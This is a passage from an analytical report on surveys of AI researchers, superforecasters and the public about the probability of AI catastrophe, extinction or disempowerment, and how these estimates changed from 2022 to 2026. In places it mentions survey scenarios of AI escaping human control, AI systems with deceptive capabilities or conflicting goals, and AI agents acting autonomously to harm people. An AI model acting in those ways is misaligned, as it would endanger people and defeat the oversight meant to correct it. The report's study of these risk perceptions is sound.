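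The public sample was 1,100 people from a panel chosen to represent the German population. The researchers recruited the 119 academic experts, most of them also in Germany, through their own networks and addresses in journals and conference papers. The scales below run from −100 to +100.

| Average rating | Experts | Public | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 | 12.5 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 | −15.4 |
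| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 | 20.5 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 | 15.7 |

Here the experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public. The absolute figures mean little, because they depend on how many alarming scenarios the researchers happened to include. Even the experts' average for overall value is slightly negative.

Brauner and colleagues then used regression, a method that finds the equation which best predicts one rating from others. They predicted each person's average rating of overall value from that person's average ratings of risk and benefit. The equations were:

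- Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

If a member of the public sees 10 more points of risk, the equation predicts that their rating of overall value falls by 3.6 points. If they see 10 more points of benefit, it rises by 7, so risk has about half the weight of benefit. For the experts, the corresponding changes are about 2 and 6 points, so risk has about a third of the weight of benefit. Benefit has more influence than risk in both groups, which suggests that fear does not dominate the public's opinion of AI.

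The gap in overall value comes mainly from the two groups' different ratings of risk and benefit, and little of it comes from the different weights they give those ratings. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' equation gives a value of about −20, almost exactly the public's own rating. The experts' equation has a smaller weight for risk but also a lower baseline, and the two nearly cancel out here. Under the experts' equation, the experts' higher benefit ratings account for about 13 points of the 16-point gap, and their lower risk ratings account for only 3. Risk accounts for more of the gap under the public's equation, but benefit still accounts for over two-thirds.

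With only 119 experts surveyed, the weight they gave to risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.3, and at the upper end they would balance risk against benefit much as the public does. The regression also doesn't show that ratings of risk and benefit cause the overall opinion. People may rate AI's risks high and its benefits low because they already dislike it. This tendency seems stronger among the public, whose ratings of risk and benefit had a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 for the experts. The experts more often judged the two separately, which fits the large ambivalent class that Bao and colleagues found among scientists.

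### Why general attitudes say little about catastrophe

A person can view AI favourably and still think it has a high chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that AI will greatly improve people's lives and a 10 per cent chance that it will kill most people. If asked whether AI's effect over the next 20 years will be positive, this researcher could honestly say yes. So could a researcher who thinks catastrophe is impossible, and a survey would count both as optimists. Asking whether benefits outweigh risks has the same problem, because the answers don't show which risks people had in mind or how likely they thought those risks were.

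Most of the specific questions concern harms that are already happening or are easy to imagine in daily life. How much someone worries about job losses or false information is a poor measure of how likely they think mass death is. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name their greatest worry about AI, only about 3 per cent named existential risk, but someone can worry most about a common harm and still assign a worrying probability to a much worse one.

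Brauner and colleagues included scenarios in which AI destroys humanity or escapes human control, and the experts thought both much less likely than the public did. This fits the usual pattern of experts seeing less risk than the public, even on the outcome where a reversal seems most plausible. But the evidence is thin. Each person rated only 15 of the 71 scenarios, so an average of about 25 experts judged each one, and more than half of the expert sample described themselves as only well informed about AI or as having basic knowledge of it. The question covered only the next ten years. A six-point scale also cannot distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in twenty, which is a very important difference when the outcome is the end of humanity.

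Experts may also give catastrophe a higher probability than the public does, because they expect AI to change the world more. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's participants to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale of technological importance, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average in 2026 was 8.06 and the public's was 7.25. A technology as important as electricity could do more good, and more harm, than one as important as credit cards, so experts' higher expectations may also account for much of their optimism about AI in general.

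## What chance of catastrophe do AI researchers give, and has it changed since 2022?

In both 2022 and 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Figures from later studies are higher, but they come from different people answering different questions, so it is unclear whether researchers have become more worried since 2023.

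### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, first surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results of the two later surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025).

The surveys sampled people who had recently published AI research. In 2022 the survey team wrote to a random half of the previous year's authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 people responded. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to every author whose address they could find. Of 20,066 addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question. The response rates were 17 per cent in 2022 and 15 per cent in 2023.

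The 2023 invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Respondents received $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. Most were not AI safety specialists, and only about one in ten had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who declined may still have had different views. One of them, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, objected to what he saw as a "doomer" slant in many of the questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

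In the main question on catastrophe, the researchers asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without setting a time limit. They gave each version of the question to a random subset of respondents to keep the survey short and test different wordings. This version had 149 answers in 2022 and 1,321 in 2023.

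Newspapers often report the result as a 5 per cent risk of extinction, but the question also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. Grace (2025) says in *FAQ*, a post about the survey's methods, that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction. Some respondents named other outcomes in their written comments.

### Why the mean is three times the median

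The median answer to the main question was 5 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, while the mean rose slightly, from 15.7 to 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher than the median because a sizeable minority of researchers gave very high answers.

In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents answered 5 per cent or less, so their average was between 0 and 5 per cent. For the overall average to reach 16.2 per cent, the other half must have averaged between about 27 and 32 per cent. The two halves therefore differed widely, and perhaps few researchers gave an answer close to the overall average.

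An outsider who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean as their own probability. But a few careless answers of 80 or 90 per cent can raise the mean a good deal.

### Optimists who see a chance of disaster

All respondents also answered a broader question about high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that it would exist at some point and divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives these averages:

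| Long-run effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (for example, people flourishing far more than now) | 10% | 23% |
| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (for example, human extinction) | 5% | 9% |

Respondents gave a good outcome a mean probability of 52 per cent and a bad one 27 per cent. Grace and colleagues report that 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

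Similarly, 59 per cent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good outcome. Many researchers apparently think advanced AI will have very large effects but are unsure whether those effects will be good or bad.

### What changed between 2022 and 2023

A difference between two surveys is evidence of a change in opinion only if comparable samples answered the same question. The 2022 and 2023 surveys come close to meeting this condition. Their questions were nearly identical. The 2023 survey covered more conferences and a journal, but respondents who had published at the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the full sample. However, 95 per cent of respondents finished the survey in 2023, compared with 73 per cent in 2022.

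| Repeated question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment: median | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment: mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome through loss of control over AI: median | 10% | 10% |
| The same outcome through loss of control over AI: mean | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Extremely bad long-run effect: median | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad long-run effect: mean | 14% | 9% |
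| Year with an even chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 |

None of the median estimates for catastrophe changed. The means for extinction or disempowerment changed by about a percentage point or less, and in opposite directions. Because the main question had only 149 answers in 2022, the margin of error on the change in its mean is nearly four percentage points either way. A small rise or fall is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

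The only clear change was that respondents thought an extremely bad effect less likely. The mean probability they gave it fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share who gave it at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall, given 559 answers in the first year and 2,704 in the second. Respondents also gave slightly less probability to extremely good effects, so they moved towards the middle rather than simply becoming more optimistic. Different completion rates in the two years may account for some of these changes.

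A fall is surprising because, between the two surveys, ChatGPT came out, prominent scientists signed public warnings about AI, and researchers brought forward their forecast for high-level machine intelligence by 13 years. Experts tend to associate faster progress with greater danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, their forecasts implied that a deadly global catastrophe was about five times as likely if AI progressed rapidly as if it progressed slowly.

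The AI Impacts figures did not rise, possibly because the main question had no time limit. The question was whether AI would ever cause extinction or disempowerment, and someone who now expects powerful AI in 2047 instead of 2060 can consider it just as dangerous as before. Answers to a question about the next 20 years might have risen.

Opinion had changed more between 2016 and 2022, when the median probability of an extremely good effect fell from 20 to 10 per cent. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 to 68 per cent, and it was 70 per cent in 2023. But the median for an extremely bad effect was already 5 per cent in 2016. In a separate 2019 survey of 524 authors from the same two conferences, it was 2 per cent. The typical estimate of disaster therefore stayed low over these seven years and showed no steady trend.

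These answers are old for such a fast-moving field. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers in summer 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer (Tech Brew, 2025). The AI Impacts figures are older and show what researchers thought within a year of ChatGPT's release.

### Twenty-four risks over five years

A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covered a much shorter period and set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In late 2025, 272 AI experts from around the world judged 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland led the project, and many of the experts are also named as authors.

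The study used the Delphi method, which collects opinions in rounds, in this case three. Experts first give their ratings and reasons anonymously, then see what the others wrote and can revise their own ratings. The method is meant to remove disagreements caused by misread definitions or overlooked arguments, and anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. But the final answers are no longer independent, so close agreement among 272 people in the last round is weaker evidence than the same agreement would be if they had never seen each other's answers.

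The 24 risks came from an earlier review of 74 lists of AI risks, and they ranged from discrimination and false information to weapons and cyberattacks. For each risk, the experts spread their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Harm counted as catastrophic if it passed any of several thresholds, including:

- more than a million deaths;
- more than 100 billion US dollars in financial loss;
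- damage on the scale of a civilisation to something that is hard to count, such as democracy or privacy.

The experts considered two scenarios. In the first, business as usual, governments and organisations continue their existing practices but take no further measures against AI's risks. In this scenario, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks.

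The highest average was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities. This category covers systems whose skills, such as deception, hacking or weapons design, could cause mass harm through misuse, an accident or goals that conflict with people's. The average for competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems, was 16.6 per cent. The margins of error were about five percentage points either way.

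In the second scenario, governments and organisations adopt pragmatic measures to reduce the risks. Only five risks stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. But all 24 stayed above 5 per cent, a level that MIT's Sloan business school describes as far above standard limits for tolerable risk.

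Competitive dynamics is not among the five, although it tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity under business as usual. The experts apparently thought practical measures could do a lot about racing. They were less hopeful about inequality and environmental damage, which are very different from the sudden disasters people usually have in mind when they discuss AI catastrophe.

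The thresholds make these percentages hard to interpret. Hurricane Katrina caused more than 100 billion dollars of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people, so it would have passed the financial threshold but fallen far short of the one for deaths. An expert who gives a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled cyberattacks may be thinking only of large financial losses at banks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and that the thresholds may not be equally severe. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

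The published percentages are means, so if the experts' answers were as skewed as those in the AI Impacts surveys, the typical expert gave much less than 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

The study had no question about the chance that at least one of the 24 risks would lead to catastrophe. That chance depends on how much the risks overlap. If the other risks led to catastrophe only when dangerous capabilities also did, it would be 21.5 per cent. If the risks were independent, and 18 of them each had a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe and the other six a 5 per cent chance, it would be about 89 per cent.

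The categories overlap, since an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under dangerous capabilities or under weapons. But few people would expect even a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe within five years, so the separate estimates may also be too high. The study probably ranks the risks more reliably than it measures their size.

### Higher figures since 2023

The figures of 5 per cent in 2023 and 21.5 per cent in 2025 do not show that experts' estimates quadrupled, because the first is a median and the second is a mean. The first is also about extinction or disempowerment at any time, while the second is about a far less severe outcome within five years. The shorter period should lower the estimate and the weaker threshold should raise it, but nobody knows by how much. The two figures also come from different groups of people.

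Question wording alone can shift researchers' answers by more than any change AI Impacts found over time. In its October 2023 survey, the same pool of researchers gave a mean chance of 9 per cent for an extremely bad effect and 16.2 per cent for extinction or disempowerment. That seven-point gap is bigger than the five-point fall between 2022 and 2023.

Surveying a different group can change the results even more. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that three-quarters of a group of volunteer AI forecasters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. In 2023, 38 per cent of the AI Impacts respondents had given 10 per cent or more. Epoch AI describes its volunteers as junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety.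 The two groups probably differed all along, so the gap is not evidence that researchers in general had become more worried.

The most suggestive sign of growing concern is about policy. In November 2026, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems. AI Impacts had asked a related question in 2023, about which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future:

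| Preferred rate of AI progress, 2023 | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

In 2023, 35 per cent wanted slower progress and 38 per cent wanted faster. The rise from 35 per cent to more than half in 2026 may not reflect a large change in opinion, because the questions differed. The 2023 question was about AI progress in general and had no option to stop, while the 2026 result is about frontier systems. Someone could want AI to advance quickly in medicine and also want the largest companies to slow down.

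Even a real shift among researchers towards slowing AI development would not show that they now think catastrophe is more likely. A researcher who has always put the chance at 5 per cent might have accepted that risk when powerful AI seemed decades away, but want more time to prepare now that it seems close.

In another 2026 survey, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts, rather than AI researchers, about AI and world politics in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that only 5 per cent expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. More than 70 per cent named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. A person can think that only an accident would move governments and still consider one unlikely, so this result is not a forecast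 that an accident will happen.

Better evidence of a trend may come from AI Impacts, which ran its survey for a fourth time in 2024. Grace says the group has asked almost entirely identical questions every year, so the new results could be compared directly with those of 2022 and 2023. In October 2025 Grace still described the 2024 results as "coming soon".

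## What chance of catastrophe does the public see, and has it changed since 2022?

In 2023, the median American put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 15 per cent, and few people worried about AI day to day. Concern about extinction then fell, but by April 2026 it had returned to about its 2023 level. Polls from September 2026 show large majorities seeing a danger, but most of these polls asked questions that earlier polls had not asked. The best of the repeated questions shows a clear rise only among liberals.

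### Estimates from 2023

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults online how likely AI was to cause human extinction. After adjusting the results to match the population, it estimated that 9 per cent of adults thought this at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 per cent within 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely".

In June, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 people to estimate the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median answer was 15 per cent. The mean was 26 per cent because, as with AI researchers, a minority gave very high answers. The most common answer was about 1 per cent, and an estimated 13 per cent of adults would have answered exactly zero.

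The April survey's 9 per cent is a share of people, while the June survey's 15 per cent is a probability. Someone who gives extinction a 15 per cent chance might well call it only "slightly likely", and would then not be counted in April's 9 or 22 per cent. The public's median of 15 per cent is three times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in the same year, but the researchers answered a different question. Rethink Priorities warned that respondents may not fully understand what their percentages imply, and that the question's format could easily change their answers.

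In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 adults how likely AI was to end humanity, and 44 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely. That was twice the share who had told Rethink Priorities that extinction was at least moderately likely within 50 years. YouGov set no time limit, so some of its respondents may have been thinking of the distant future.

### A question repeated since 2023

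Most polls on AI measure opinion at a single point in time, and Our World in Data's *Data update* notes that comparable results over many years are rare. The most useful series on catastrophe comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
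| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

YouGov asked 20,810 adults in the first of these polls and 1,989 in November 2023. Later samples were mostly about 1,100, with a margin of error of around four percentage points. The ten-point fall by late 2024, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, is therefore probably real, and so is most of the recovery that YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026) recorded. The difference between the first and last rows is too small to show a real change.

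The first poll could have exaggerated concern, because an earlier question in it mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov checked this a few days later with another poll, which moved that question to the end, also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. Again, 46 per cent were concerned.

Public attention is a more likely reason for the high starting point. YouGov ran the first poll shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause in some AI development. Concern may have faded as the letter dropped out of the news. The series has no result from 2022, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT's release that November made people more concerned.

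In a small survey series, the Existential Risk Observatory found that the share of Americans who named AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction rose from 7 per cent in December 2022 to 24 per cent in 2026. More people now seem to think of the danger themselves, but the share who expressed concern when YouGov asked about it was no higher in April 2026 than three years earlier.

General opinion of AI also worsened during the recovery. The share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025, and was 46 per cent in April 2026. By contrast, Gallup (2026) found that 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025 but still more than in 2023 or 2024.

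People more familiar with AI seemed more concerned that it would end humanity. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63 per cent of those who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. In late 2024, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36 per cent overall. Age may explain some of this, since adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65, and younger adults may also use AI more.

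Chapman University's regular survey of Americans' fears found the opposite in spring 2026. People who used AI a lot worried about it less, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026). But the survey covered fears such as AI harming politics, the economy and personal relationships, so frequent users could be calmer about those and still be more concerned about extinction.

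### Believing, worrying and setting priorities

Someone can agree that AI might end humanity, rarely think about it, and vote on the cost of living. Polls measure these attitudes with different questions:

- **Assent** is agreeing, when a pollster asks, that a risk exists or is likely.
- **Worry** is how much the risk troubles a person in ordinary life.
- **Priority** is where the person places the risk among other problems.

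YouGov's word "concerned" can cover both thinking a harm is likely and worrying about it, so Rethink Priorities asked about likelihood and daily worry separately. In April 2023, 72 per cent of adults worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects, and fewer than 10 per cent worried a lot. Worry was more strongly associated with expecting AI to do net harm than with expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggested that people find it easier to imagine losing a job than the end of humanity.

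In the June survey, Rethink Priorities showed people a public statement by AI scientists and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An estimated 59 per cent of adults agreed with the statement, but 68 per cent worried about AI only a little or not at all.

People can agree that AI should be a priority without giving up another priority. In April, when Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction, only 4 per cent picked AI, while 42 per cent picked nuclear war. Among those who disagreed with the statement in June, the most common reason was that other problems mattered more, according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. About 23 per cent of those who disagreed rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

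AI still ranked fairly low two years later. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults to choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. Of these adults, 55 per cent chose nuclear war, 34 per cent chose climate change and 16 per cent chose AI or robots. People were also much more concerned about AI's nearer harms than about extinction. In the spring 2026 poll, 63 per cent were very concerned about misleading deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio), 45 per cent about AI replacing jobs and 18 per cent about AI ending the human race.

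The gap between belief and priority is clearest in a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 per cent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI in their top two, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. Roughly one in thirteen of those who thought extinction likely therefore prioritised AI, which, allowing for rounding, is hardly more than the share among all voters.

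The magazine's headline claim that these voters "don't care" is an overstatement. Voters could list only two issues, and someone who expects extinction in the distant future could reasonably put the economy and health care first. People may also think they can do little about the risk. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly.

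Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tested political messages about AI, found that people supported six policy proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The proposals included an emergency "kill switch" for AI and tighter controls on exports of AI chips.

### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters asked about catastrophe in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning and the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for the news outlet Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives most of the results, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds the share who saw little or no risk.

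| Risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% |
| Significant | 20% |
| Moderate | 26% |
| Very small or none | 22% |
| Any other answer | 15% |

Together, the first three rows show that 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk. This is compatible with the early-summer result from The Argument, in which 27 per cent said extinction was likely. A person who puts the chance at 10 per cent could truthfully call extinction unlikely and the risk moderate.

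The most alarmed group also looks about as large as it did three years earlier. In April 2023, 17 per cent of Americans told YouGov that AI was "very likely" to end humanity, and in September 2026, 17 per cent told Public First that the risk was "almost certain". The polls' wording differs too much to measure a change, but the results show no sign of a surge in this group.

Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38 per cent of American adults were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The combined 73 per cent is far above any figure in YouGov's series. But it is easier to be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause" the end of the human race.

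Similar shares had already agreed with a similarly weak statement in 2023. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's account of a YouGov survey of registered voters, reports that 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race.

People also have different kinds of disaster in mind. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) doing so autonomously. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. That question includes harms much smaller than extinction, so its result cannot be combined with those of the other polls.

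CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent wanted a pause and 31 per cent wanted development to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47 per cent chose slower development and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Some of those who wanted a pause in the Politico poll might have chosen a slowdown if it had been an option.

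### What could explain a rise in 2026

Changed questions account for much of the apparent jump from YouGov's 45 per cent in April to the majorities of September. But some of the rise is real. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026:

| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
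| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

If liberals are about a quarter of adults and nobody else changed their mind, a 19-point rise among them would lift the national figure by about five points, to around 50 per cent. That increase would be noticeable, but much smaller than the headlines about September's polls suggest. Part of the rise among liberals could also have come before April without being visible in the total, because five points is close to the margin of error of YouGov's usual polls.

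Warnings from inside AI companies are a plausible cause. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warned that the technology could kill humanity were sincere, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. People apparently gave the warnings some weight even though, in Quinnipiac's survey, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Perhaps they find executives more believable when the message could hurt sales.

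Engagious had tested such warnings before September by telling people that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, which matches the pattern in YouGov's figures. The test measured how convincing people found the argument, not whether it changed their opinion.

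Party politics could produce the same pattern. President Trump had played down fears about AI, and conservatives who might otherwise have become more concerned may have followed him. In the 2023 poll of registered voters, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to see AI as a threat to humanity. By late September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Even so, 60 per cent of Trump voters in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70 per cent of Kamala Harris voters.

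The effects of incidents and warnings on public opinion are hard to separate because both were in the news at once. On the day Politico published its poll, The Express Tribune carried a story about OpenAI's agents and the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An incident can frighten people directly, make an insider's warning more believable, or give newspapers a reason to print the warning. Polls taken afterward cannot show which effect was largest. To find out, researchers would need to have interviewed the same people before and after each event, or shown different news stories to randomly chosen groups.

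Some of the growth in concern about AI began before the September warnings, although the results that show this are not about extinction. In spring 2026, fears about AI entered the top ten in Chapman University's survey for the first time. AI harming the political process came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy came seventh. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 per cent in April 2025.

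In September, Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. If the warnings made people more concerned about human survival, they don't seem to have changed what people expected from AI in their own lives.

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that concern also rose in Britain after the same week of warnings. This suggests that American party politics was not the only cause, although worry about AI's impact in general includes much more than catastrophe.

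## Who gives the higher figure when all groups answer the same question?

AI experts give a higher probability than the public to a serious but limited AI disaster. In 2026 the experts' median probability of one by 2050 was 62 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the American public. For the worst outcomes, including human extinction, American voters gave a higher probability than AI researchers when both groups answered identical questions in a 2023 survey. Superforecasters agree with the experts about limited disasters, but in 2022 their probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about an eighth of that given by AI specialists.

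### How LEAP collects its forecasts

The 2026 figures come from LEAP, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They wanted experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so they recruited 339 people from among highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned that label by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

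Panellists get a new survey every month. When the answer is a number or a date, they give a middle estimate, which they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. They also give a low estimate, which they think the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below, and a high one, which they think it has a one-in-four chance of exceeding. They write down their reasons too. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, far longer than people spend on most opinion polls.

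Every group in LEAP answers the same question at the same time. This avoids the main problem with the 2023 figures for AI researchers and the public, which came from differently worded surveys.

### A disaster with at least 50 deaths

In LEAP's ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least 100 billion dollars of damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62 per cent among the experts, 70 per cent among the superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public.

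This clearly reverses the classic pattern. The experts and superforecasters both gave an even chance that the event, if it happened at all, would come by 2035, and a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. The superforecasters' medians therefore imply a probability of 35 per cent (half of 70 per cent) by 2035, roughly the same as the public gave for 2050.

However, the threshold is low enough that a single airliner crash could pass it. The forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors AI had introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Most of these causes don't require an AI system with goals of its own, so someone could think such an event very likely and still dismiss the idea that AI will end humanity.

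The public's 35 per cent may be low partly because LEAP's public group was far more optimistic about AI than Pew's random sample. A more typical group might see more danger, but its median would have to be nearly double that figure to match the experts'.

### A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity

The same survey included a question about a far larger AI catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. Panellists considered two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. These are the experts' medians:

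| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the experts thought the larger catastrophe was less than a tenth as likely by 2050 as the limited disaster. The Institute's published highlights include only the experts' medians for the larger catastrophe, so they don't show whether the reversal applies to it too.

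The experts' overall probability should lie between the two rows. An earlier LEAP question cannot supply the weights needed to combine them, because it asked panellists to predict how the panel would describe AI progress in 2030. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers pointed out that the first report had misdescribed the answers to that question, and the Institute corrected it.

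The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause. With rapid AI progress, their median estimate was 15 per cent by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30 per cent. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, so a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others thought the other dangers were substantial even without AI.

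In their written reasons, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity. On this view, a high probability of a limited disaster makes an enormous one less likely. The 62 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how likely the same people think mass death is.

### The tournament of 2022

An older study, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), did compare experts with superforecasters on a catastrophe of this size and on extinction. It ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, mostly on particular threats such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and could revise them.

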